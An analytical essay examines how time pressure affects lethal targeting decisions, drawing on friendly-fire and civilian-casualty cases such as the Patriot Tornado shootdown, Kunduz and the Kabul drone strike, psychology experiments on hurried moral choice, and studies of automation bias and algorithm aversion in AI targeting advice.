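Patriot missile crews faced a similar problem in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, except that software made the mistaken identification. A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The American crew fired, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to the aircraft's destruction, which may include time before the crew had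 to decide.

No missile was about to hit the battery, but the crew could not know that, and a real one would have given them no more time to decide. The system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board concluded that if this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A delay might therefore have prevented the shootdown even if the crew had done nothing with the extra time.

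The crew had little evidence that the Tornado was friendly. They queried its transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board named eight contributory factors, one of which was the crew's training and firing doctrine. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement.

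Another Patriot unit shot down an American aircraft in the same war, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both cases and warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. But it did report a figure that most inquiries omit, the number of friendly flights that crews could have misidentified. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been about friendly aircraft. A crew trained to trust every alarm would then fire on friendly aircraft fairly regularly, even if the software had performed well in testing.

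The same crews probably saved lives. None of the nine ballistic missiles did any damage, and the board judged missile defence in the war a substantial success. It thought a largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for airspace full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

### Whether the Vincennes crew distrusted its computer

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an article about an experiment with West Point cadets, presents the Vincennes shootdown as the opposite error, a case of algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice they would do better to follow. According to the article, the ship's combat system, Aegis, "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner", but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Others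 have used the shootdown as a warning about automation. *Time* reported that Navy leaders feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed, until leaks from Fogarty's inquiry shifted the blame to the operators.

Aegis had correct data on altitude, speed and transponder codes, and Kahn and colleagues are right that these data were better than what people were telling Captain Rogers. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system alone. But the inquiry's record does not support the claim that Aegis identified an airliner. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

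But the case is better evidence about poor displays and misplaced trust in colleagues than about a general attitude to machines. The adviser didn't look at the altitude on his screen, because colleagues he trusted had already told him what he thought it would show. The large displays that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time. And the original error came from believing an electronic reading too readily, which is closer to automation bias than to rejecting a machine's advice.

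### The deadline at the Kunduz river

Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz in northern Afghanistan, had far longer to decide than Rogers. On 3 September 2009 insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers, which then got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the base. The insurgents got people from nearby villages to help drain off fuel. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes what happened next.

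| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8 p.m. | An informant tells the base about the hijacking |
| 12.15 a.m. | An American aircraft finds the tankers |
| 12.48 a.m. | The aircraft leaves, low on fuel |
| About 1 a.m. | Klein declares "troops in contact" |
| 1.10 a.m. | Two American F-15 jets arrive |
| 1.49 a.m. | The jets drop two 500-pound bombs |

Klein could give three reasons for hurrying, and they do not stand up equally well.

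The declaration of "troops in contact" was untrue, because no NATO-led troops were in actual contact with insurgents. Headquarters had told Klein's air controller, the soldier who spoke to the pilots, that he could have another aircraft only in such an emergency, so Klein declared one. Klein told a parliamentary inquiry that he needed aircraft to keep watch on the insurgents and had no other quick and reliable way to do so (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 6. Sitzung des Verteidigungsausschusses als 1. Untersuchungsausschuss*, 2010). That may explain why he made the claim. The World Socialist Web Site (2009), a partisan outlet relaying *Der Spiegel*'s account of NATO's investigation, reports that the pilots asked twice about enemy contact and received a false answer both times. The false claim thus also became part of their reason to bomb.

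Klein told the inquiry that another mission could have called the jets away at any moment, according to The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010). This limited how long he had to strike, but did not by itself make waiting unsafe. An hour earlier, when the first aircraft, a B-1 bomber, was about to leave, he had refused to let it attack because he did not know enough about the situation. He testified that he had not wanted anyone to rush him. By 1.49 a.m. he had more reports, but on the central question of whether civilians were present, they all came from the same informant.

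His fear that the tankers would become bombs had some basis. Ten days earlier a tanker bomb in Kandahar had killed 39 people, and he had warnings of an attack on his own base. He believed that the tankers, once freed, could reach a weak police post and then the base within minutes. But the tankers had been stuck for hours, and he would have seen them move as long as aircraft were overhead. The danger was possible but not imminent, and it became urgent only because he also feared losing the jets.

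The pilots suggested flying low over the sandbank to scatter the people there, but Klein refused. A low pass would have ruined an attack meant to kill the fighters, but would have done little harm if his main aim was to keep the tankers from reaching the base, though the insurgents might have come back for the vehicles later. The German Federal Prosecutor accepted that the strike was meant both to destroy the tankers with their fuel and to kill Taliban fighters, and noted that a warning could have thwarted the second aim. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, the Social Democrats' group in parliament, concluded from the same inquiry that the strike had been offensive and not a defence against "rolling bombs".

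Klein did check repeatedly for civilians, but he relied on a single informant. A captain went back to the informant at least seven times, through an interpreter and out of Klein's hearing, and each time reported that only insurgents were present. The informant's description matched the video from the aircraft, which impressed Klein and later the prosecutor. But the video could confirm only that there were trucks and people on a sandbank. Taliban fighters and villagers dressed alike, so it could not show whether the people were insurgents. Klein also decided against waking his staff for advice, because he thought they would have no further information and he wanted them to rest after a hard day's fighting. Someone new to the problem might have asked why 70 people would be needed to guard two stranded tankers.

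The strike killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, aged twelve and eight, but nobody has established how many others died. The prosecutor thought about 50 people were probably killed or injured. Germany paid the families of 91 dead. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, cites an early German military estimate of between 17 and 142 deaths.

The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010, finding that Klein had believed only insurgents were present and that he could not have taken further precautions in time. The second finding rests largely on Klein's own view of the deadline. The prosecutor added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage, and that any breach of NATO's stricter rules was irrelevant to whether the strike was lawful. The European Court of Human Rights later found Germany's investigation adequate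 but did not rule on the strike itself. Politicians were harsher than the prosecutor, and *Die Katastrophe von Kundus*, by the Left party's parliamentary group, concludes that Klein broke NATO's rules. According to a text by the Left party politician Matthias W. Birkwald, the defence minister called the strike "militarily not appropriate" in December 2009.

### Mistakes with hours to spare

Six years later, on 3 October 2015, in the same city, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). It fired for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The intended target was a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. According to US Central Command's investigation, the rush that caused harm came well before the attack. The crew took off more than an hour early to answer an urgent call, without a full briefing or the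 no-strike list, and a communications failure then kept them from receiving the list in flight.

The crew left their normal flight path over the city to avoid a missile threat. From there, the target's coordinates led their system to an open field, so they searched for a building that fitted a spoken description and chose the hospital. When they returned to their normal path, the system pointed to the correct building, but they still relied on the description. This case fits algorithm aversion better than the Vincennes does, since the crew had seen the system fail once and then disregarded its correct answer.

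The commander on the ground authorised the attack without being able to see either building. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that they matched an entry on it. A person can compare two sets of coordinates quickly, and software can do it instantly. MSF staff telephoned the military some ten minutes into the attack, but the firing continued. Central Command found breaches of the rules of engagement and of the law of armed conflict, but no war crime, because the crew had not known that they were firing on a hospital. It also blamed fatigue after days of intense fighting. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody faced criminal charges.

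On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul mistakenly killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after a team had watched the target for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport, and intelligence suggested another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. Drone operators followed such a car through the day and fired once it had parked in a courtyard. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers that the team took for explosives probably held water.

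Long surveillance need not produce much evidence. In probability theory, an observation changes the odds of a belief according to this rule:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if he is a bomber ÷ chance of it if he is not)

An aid worker also drives around the city, picks up colleagues and loads containers. If each of those acts is as likely from an aid worker as from a bomber, eight hours of watching do not change the odds that Ahmadi is a bomber. If the watchers mistakenly assume that each act is twice as likely from a bomber, five such acts multiply their odds by 32 without giving them any real evidence. The team needed information that would distinguish the two explanations, such as who owned the office Ahmadi kept visiting.

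The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and called it an honest mistake that broke no law. He blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss at the time. The threat to the airport was real, but the team only assumed that it came from this car. Said recommended having someone present to challenge the team's conclusion. If the same people had spent more hours working from the same assumption, the strike would probably have become more likely.

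### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

A short deadline does not always lead to firing. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether this was an attack, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had been only about half sure. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches.

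Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might not have retaliated even if he had reported an attack. But like the Patriot crew, he had a system reporting a threat with high confidence, a few minutes at most to decide, and a doctrine that favoured speed. He had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and the alarm did not fit it. The Patriot crew had trained on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms, so they had less to compare their screen with. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly during the alert.

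### What inquiries leave out

Investigators study incidents because people died in them, so case reports rarely show whether haste makes such incidents more likely. If eight in ten disasters followed a hurried decision, that would count against haste if only two in ten of all decisions were hurried, but not if eight in ten were. Case reports almost never give the share of all decisions that were hurried. The day before the Vincennes fired, another American warship, USS Halsey, had to warn away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. Halsey's captain may have faced much the same choice as Rogers, but the encounter gets one sentence in Crowe's review and had no inquiry of its own.

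Holding fire can also lead to deaths, and a navy that learns only from its latest disaster may alternate between firing too late and firing too soon. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles before the ship defended itself, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then made clear to its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the things that influenced Rogers a year later.

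Readers of these reports know how each case ends, which makes the missed check look easier than it was. They notice the climbing altitude because they know the plane was an airliner, but in the control room it was one number among dozens. Most of the reviewers served in the armed forces that had done the killing, so they risked the opposite bias of excusing an error by stressing how little time there was.

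Investigators also cannot always rely on memory. Several of the Vincennes crew recalled that the plane had been at about 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. The ship's data tapes show that it was above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired and passed 7,800 feet only as it fell after the missiles struck. The first official account repeated the crew's mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first said that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. Fogarty could correct this because the ship had recorded what its consoles showed. For the calls to the informant at Kunduz, however, the prosecutor had to rely on the account of the captain who passed the answers to Klein.

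## Experiments on time pressure and moral choice

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments include the people who hurried and got it right. Researchers randomly assign people more or less time for the same problem and compare what they do. Psychologists have done this since about 1970 with seminary students, trolley problems and simulated gunmen. Their results conflict, partly because different studies limited the time for different steps, such as noticing a problem, reading about it or answering it.

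### Hurried helpers

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to a nearby building and record a short talk. An assistant told some students that they were already late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among the students with time to spare, 63 percent helped him, compared with 45 percent of those told to go straight over and 10 percent of those told they were late. Students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan, the traveller in the Bible who stops for an injured stranger, helped more often than those with another topic (53 percent against 29), but with so few people that gap could be chance.

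Sixteen students helped in all: five of eight in one group, ten of 22 in another and one of the ten who were late. The groups were so small that two more helpers among the late students would have tripled their rate.

In interviews afterwards, nearly all the hurried students remembered the man and thought he might have needed help. Many had not realised this as they passed him. Others seem to have noticed but kept going because the experimenter was relying on them to be on time, and they looked anxious when they arrived. An officer can likewise overlook the family at the farmhouse, or see them but put the troops waiting for the strike first. A reminder about civilians might prevent the oversight but would do little about the conflict of loyalties.

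Later studies have had mixed results. *ABHBench* (2026), a paper on testing the moral choices of AI models, reports that hurried people in one virtual environment helped strangers less often, as in the Princeton experiment. It also reports that players of a commercial video game were more likely to choose the morally sound option when a countdown was running. The game's designers had decided which choices got a timer, so the countdown may not have caused the difference.

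Zhang and Huang (2026), in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, assigned deadlines at random and found the opposite of the Princeton result. They gave 150 people at a Chinese university 30 everyday scenarios in which helping someone in danger meant abandoning an important task. Participants chose to help in 34 percent of cases with no time limit, 62 percent with three seconds and 69 percent with 1.9 seconds. But the clock started only after they had read the scenario, so the deadline could not keep them from noticing that someone was in danger. Helping also required only a key press, and hurried people may give whichever answer sounds good. The published statistics are slightly doubtful too, since the effect size reported for this experiment is about half of what the accompanying test result implies.

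Zhang and Huang then varied who was in trouble, with 120 new participants. Compared with no time limit, a 1.9-second limit raised help for a stranger from 19 to 35 percent and help for a friend from 91 to 98 percent. Whether the person in trouble was a friend or a stranger mattered far more than the time limit. If this holds outside the laboratory, an officer weighing the lives of familiar soldiers against those of strangers would be influenced more by familiarity than by the deadline.

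When real money was at stake, time pressure made no clear difference to how often people gave it away. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) let 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States keep a small sum or give it to charity. People with at most seven seconds to choose gave it away 44 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for people who had to wait at least seven seconds. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) cites a meta-analysis that found an average increase of only 3.1 percent in generous or cooperative choices when researchers limited deliberation or encouraged intuition.

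### Killing one person to save several

Much of the research on time pressure and moral judgement uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which killing one person saves several. The utilitarian answer is to approve the killing because it leaves more people alive, while the deontological answer is to refuse because killing an innocent person is wrong whatever the result. The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed that refusal comes from a fast emotional reaction, and approval from slower reasoning that overrides it. If so, people with less time to decide should refuse more often.

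Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested how time pressure affects moral choices in 67 psychology students in Basel. After reading each dilemma, about half of them had at most eight seconds to answer, and the others had to wait three minutes. Some dilemmas required using force on a victim as a means of saving the others, such as throwing a passenger out of an overloaded lifeboat. In these, students refused in 52 percent of the hurried answers and 31 percent of the slow ones, a moderate effect. In a second experiment, the researchers only told 80 students either to answer quickly or to think thoroughly, and the refusal rates were 50 and 32 percent, respectively.

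If this carried over to targeting, a hurried commander would be more reluctant to kill, which is not what critics of speed fear. But time made no reliable difference in dilemmas where the victim's death was a side effect, as civilian deaths are in a lawful strike. Even the study that best supports an effect of time therefore gives little reason to expect time pressure to change how commanders weigh civilian deaths, though it included only two side-effect dilemmas.

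Suter and Hertwig also had 34 students spend the three minutes on a distraction and then answer by intuition. These students refused 31 percent of the time, the same rate as those who had deliberated, so any effect of the three minutes did not seem to require conscious reasoning.

Tinghög and colleagues put four dilemmas to their much larger sample. Half the people had 35 seconds to answer, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Averaged over the dilemmas, the hurried group approved the killing 48.6 percent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The hurried group approved more often in some dilemmas and less often in others.

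| Study and dilemma | Approved, less time | Approved, more time | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and Hertwig, first experiment: force as a means | 48% | 69% | Yes |
| Suter and Hertwig, first experiment: death as a side effect | 79% | 74% | No |
| Tinghög and colleagues: push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | 25% | 15% | Yes |
| Tinghög and colleagues: switch the trolley to another track | 66% | 59% | Yes |
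| Tinghög and colleagues: divert poisonous fumes to another room | 59% | 55% | No |
| Tinghög and colleagues: throw a dying man out of a lifeboat | 46% | 51% | Borderline |

The two studies hurried people by different amounts. Students in Basel needed about 27 seconds to read a dilemma and then had eight seconds to answer. The 35-second limit in the larger study included reading time, so it put real pressure on slow readers but hardly any on fast ones. In the delayed group, someone who read for 30 seconds had to wait only five more before answering. Tinghög and colleagues checked that a deadline made people more intuitive, but they used a jellybean puzzle with limits of seven and 20 seconds. Still, their sample was large enough to detect quite a small effect, and the footbridge result is strong and opposite to what Greene's theory predicts.

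Bago and De Neys (2019) asked each person twice whether a killing was acceptable, first very quickly while busy with a second mental task, and then with no time limit. On Greene's account, most people who approved the killing in their final answer should have rejected it at first. But in the vast majority of cases they had already approved it in the hurried answer, according to a passage quoted in *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of university course notes. De Neys finds the same pattern in experiments on logic and cooperation. Deliberation changes some people's answers, but not often. De Neys concedes that nobody can prove the quick answers involved no deliberation, because there is no agreed number of seconds that separates deliberation from intuition.

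Time pressure may also change people's answers without changing their moral reasoning. The course notes describe experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which a second mental task made people more inclined to do nothing, but no less sensitive to consequences. In many dilemmas, refusing to kill means doing nothing, so a preference for inaction looks like a moral principle against killing. In a command post, the effect of doing nothing depends on the procedure. If a strike goes ahead unless somebody objects, the same preference could lead to more strikes.

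Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, raise the simpler possibility that an even split between two answers comes from people choosing at random. The hurried students in Basel did refuse about half the time. But guessing cannot explain all their answers, because their answers to the side-effect dilemmas were far from evenly split.

*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* comes closer to the question of whom to harm. Participants played a game in which they could cooperate or cheat, then punish the other player. Under time pressure, they used less of the punishment that upholds cooperation and more antisocial punishment. They also became more likely to punish regardless of what had happened in the game, so they were worse at directing punishment at the people who deserved it.

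### The distance between a dilemma and a strike

A sacrificial dilemma gives its reader certainties that a commander seldom has. The trolley will kill five people, the large man will stop it, and there are only two options. Colonel Klein at Kunduz did not know who was on the sandbank, and he could have waited, asked another source or ordered a low pass. A commander would spend much of any extra time checking facts and looking for alternatives, which dilemma experiments leave out. The dilemmas also have no agreed right answer, so whether a drop in approval from 69 to 48 percent is a change for the worse depends on one's ethics.

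Military and civilian participants also choose differently. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which participants imagined commanding a base while civilians fled shelling outside. Civilian participants divided about equally on whether to let them in, but about 80 percent of military participants refused. The military participants tended to justify refusing by its long-term effects and its effect on the whole deployment, rather than by the rules alone. The experiment did not vary decision time, so it shows only that students are poor substitutes for officers in such studies.

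The main character's role in the scenario can matter too. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, mental load generally made people more willing to sacrifice an individual for the group, but it made no difference when the main character was the commander of a military base. Although this finding concerns mental load rather than deadlines, it is another reason not to assume that a percentage measured in Basel applies to a command post.

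### Speed, accuracy and misleading evidence

Experiments can measure mistakes more easily than moral quality. An officer who has to decide whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a farm truck will be right or wrong, and usually has to give up some accuracy to decide faster. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off and often explain it with a model of accumulating evidence. In this model, a tally starts at zero. A look at the vehicle that suggests the right answer raises the tally, and one that suggests the wrong answer lowers it. The officer decides when the tally reaches a set distance from zero in either direction.

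That distance is the decision threshold, a. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence moves the tally towards the right answer, and s is the amount of random noise. The formulas are:

chance of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here exp is the exponential function and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Time pressure lowers the threshold, so the officer decides on less evidence. In the table, s is 1 and time is in arbitrary units.

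| Evidence | Threshold | Mean time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (v = 1) | 1 | 0.76 | 88% |
| Sound (v = 1) | 0.5 | 0.23 | 73% |
| Misleading (v = −1) | 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| Misleading (v = −1) | 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| Sound, but the tally starts 0.25 towards the wrong answer | 1 | 0.83 | 79% |
| Sound, but the tally starts 0.25 towards the wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.21 | 46% |
| Clearer (v = 2) | 0.5 | 0.19 | 88% |

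When the evidence is sound, halving the threshold cuts decision time by about 70 percent and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points. An officer might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy when facing an incoming missile, but would need a good reason to accept it when looking at a parked truck.

When evidence is misleading, waiting for more of it makes a wrong decision more likely. In a drift-diffusion model with a drift of −1, an officer who waits for more evidence (a higher threshold) is wrong 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for one who decides early. The team that watched Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul for eight hours was in much the same position as the officer who waits. New information can correct such a decision. If a second sensor changed the drift from −1 to 1, accuracy at the higher threshold would rise from 12 to 88 percent.

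The rows that give the wrong answer a head start (which need a slightly longer formula) represent prejudgement, as when the crew of the Vincennes treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile from the outset. Given time, sound evidence mostly overcomes a small bias of this kind, but at the lower threshold the officer does worse than chance. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) reports that Chen and Krajbich have shown that time pressure can strengthen people's existing biases in this way. A rule that presumes hostility is therefore most dangerous when people are in a hurry.

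The last row shows how AI could help. With clearer evidence, the hurried officer is as accurate as the patient one in a quarter of the time. Experiments with AI advice can test whether software supplies clearer evidence or only more evidence of the same quality.

In the model, mean decision time is longest when the evidence favours neither answer. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* reports the same pattern in moral dilemmas, where people took longest when their two inclinations were evenly matched. A log showing that an officer kept a file open for ten minutes may therefore reflect a difficult case rather than a thorough review. The model fits distinction better than proportionality because it requires a correct answer for the tally to move towards.

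### Soldiers and police with a weapon in hand

Shooting simulators test trained people on decisions with a right answer. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, military personnel chose whether to shoot at friends and foes, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they told friend from foe as well as they did without it. Unclear images were more harmful because they made participants readier to shoot, and so they hit more friends as well as more foes. The researchers varied stress rather than the deadline, but their result is evidence against the simple idea that pressure ruins judgement. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* likewise found that perceived pressure cut shooting accuracy by 14.8 percent but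 only slightly increased errors in deciding whether to shoot.

A slight increase in errors can still matter when errors are already common. *A Reasonable Officer* put 122 police officers through a realistic scenario with a man holding a knife and threatening to harm himself. Fourteen of them shot him while he was a danger only to himself, and 25 shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them and said they were filming. Five officers made both mistakes.

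Police often cannot wait for certainty. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* cites an experiment in which suspects took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise a lowered gun and fire, while officers already aiming took 380 to shoot back. With so little time, accuracy depends on looking in the right place. According to *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of 15 eye-tracking studies, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects had increased their focus on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 percent. Police cadets made better shooting decisions after training in where to look, which in the model's terms means that they raised the drift rather than the threshold.

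These encounters last seconds and involve one visible person. They are closer to the Patriot crew's minute at the screen than to a commander's deliberation over a file, and they do not involve proportionality.

### When fast expert judgement is reliable

The psychologist Gary Klein has long argued that experienced people can decide well without much time. In the 1980s Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of a response that had worked before and imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, the commander went ahead, and if not, adjusted it or considered another. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant fighting what looked like a kitchen fire felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because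 the main fire was in the basement, which also explained why the room had been too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire.

Klein's book *Sources of Power* (1998) describes a military case similar to that of the Vincennes, except that the target was identified correctly. During the 1991 Gulf War, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester saw a radar contact coming from the Kuwaiti coast and believed almost at once that it was an Iraqi missile, although American aircraft returning on the same route looked much the same on the screen. The officer had it shot down, and it was a missile. Klein later suggested that because the missile flew lower than the aircraft, it had first appeared on radar further from the coast, and that the officer had sensed this difference without being able to name it. If Klein is right about people who make judgements this way, requiring them to list alternatives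 may waste time they need.

One correct decision does not show that an expert is reliable, and the crew of the Vincennes also felt sure when they were wrong. Daniel Kahneman, best known for studying the failures of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when to trust it. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed on two requirements. The situation must contain regular cues that go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both requirements, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally cannot. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the requirements have been met.

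Experience without the right feedback may do harm. In the police scenario with the knife, each level of training was associated with 37 percent higher odds that an officer would wrongly shoot the man, and each year of service with 12 percent higher odds. One possible reason is that the training taught officers to treat a knife as a threat to themselves, but *A Reasonable Officer* shows only an association, not its cause.

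Parts of targeting can meet Kahneman and Klein's requirements. An analyst who studies thousands of images of launchers and learns each time whether the identification was right can probably become fast and reliable, until the enemy starts using decoys. Judging whether the people in a building are civilians is harder, because the visible cues are weak and an officer far away may never find out who died. Feedback on proportionality is worse still. An investigation may establish that a strike killed six people and destroyed one launcher, but the officer who approved it can check the judgement only against other people's opinions about whether six deaths were too many.

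## Experiments on trust in AI targeting advice

An officer who uses an AI decision-support system has to judge the advice as well as the target. If the software labels a truck a rocket launcher, the officer can accept the label, reject it or try to check it, and a short deadline makes checking harder. Critics of military AI mostly fear that officers will accept the software's advice too readily. Experiments give that fear some support. In some of them, however, soldiers distrusted the software, and in one, cadets apparently ignored it.

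### When following advice is a mistake

Psychologists studied automation bias long before armed forces had AI targeting tools. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people did simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid made errors of commission, acting on its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it, and errors of omission, missing events because the aid had not alerted them. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings applied this research to decision software for people who work under time pressure, including military commanders.

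An officer who approves a strike on a farm truck because the software labelled it a launcher makes an error of commission. Talbert's hotel exercise nearly ended in an error of omission, because the software had ranked the right camera too low for anyone to look at its footage.

Whether someone relies too much on advice depends on how good the advice is and how well the person would do alone. Suppose that a picture is equally likely to show a launcher or a farm truck. An officer judging alone is right with probability p, the software is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the software is right is:

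q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When an officer and the software disagree, the software is more likely to be right if it is more accurate overall. If the officer is right 77 percent of the time and the software 95 percent, the software will be right in 85 percent of their disagreements, and an officer who ignores it is showing algorithm aversion. But if the software is right only half the time, it will be right in just 23 percent of their disagreements, so ignoring it is reasonable. An experimenter therefore has to know which of the two is more accurate before calling a choice biased.

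How bad each mistake would be also matters. An officer who thinks it worse to kill a family than to let a launcher escape should want much better than even odds that the target is a launcher before following a recommendation to fire.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of a military aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

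People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. If officers show the same pattern, a one-day introduction to AI could leave them more likely to rely on it too much than no course at all. Participants' reliance on advice also varied with the difficulty of the picture, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

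In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Everyone first practised on five pictures, with no time limit and immediate feedback, learning to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. Ten more pictures followed, with time limits of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft obscured. In most trials an adviser then offered an identification. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI system or a human, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

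The main comparison used AI advice on the five easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice on easier pictures | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI's advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

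The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they are calculated from a different number of trials. Judging by the counts, the raw rates include every trial with AI advice, even those in which the advice was correct. The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of only the 870 trials, across both groups, in which the AI was wrong. The model also allows for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it, but these adjustments make little difference. If half of the advice was wrong, 20 errors in about 258 cadet trials is 7.8 percent, and 143 in about 796 public trials is 18.0 percent. The adjusted rates are the better guide to how often people follow wrong advice when they get it, but they are uncertain, especially for the cadets, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 12 percent.

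The figures of 44.4 and 45.1 percent are a poor measure of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft as friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer, but conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias, and equally common in the two groups.

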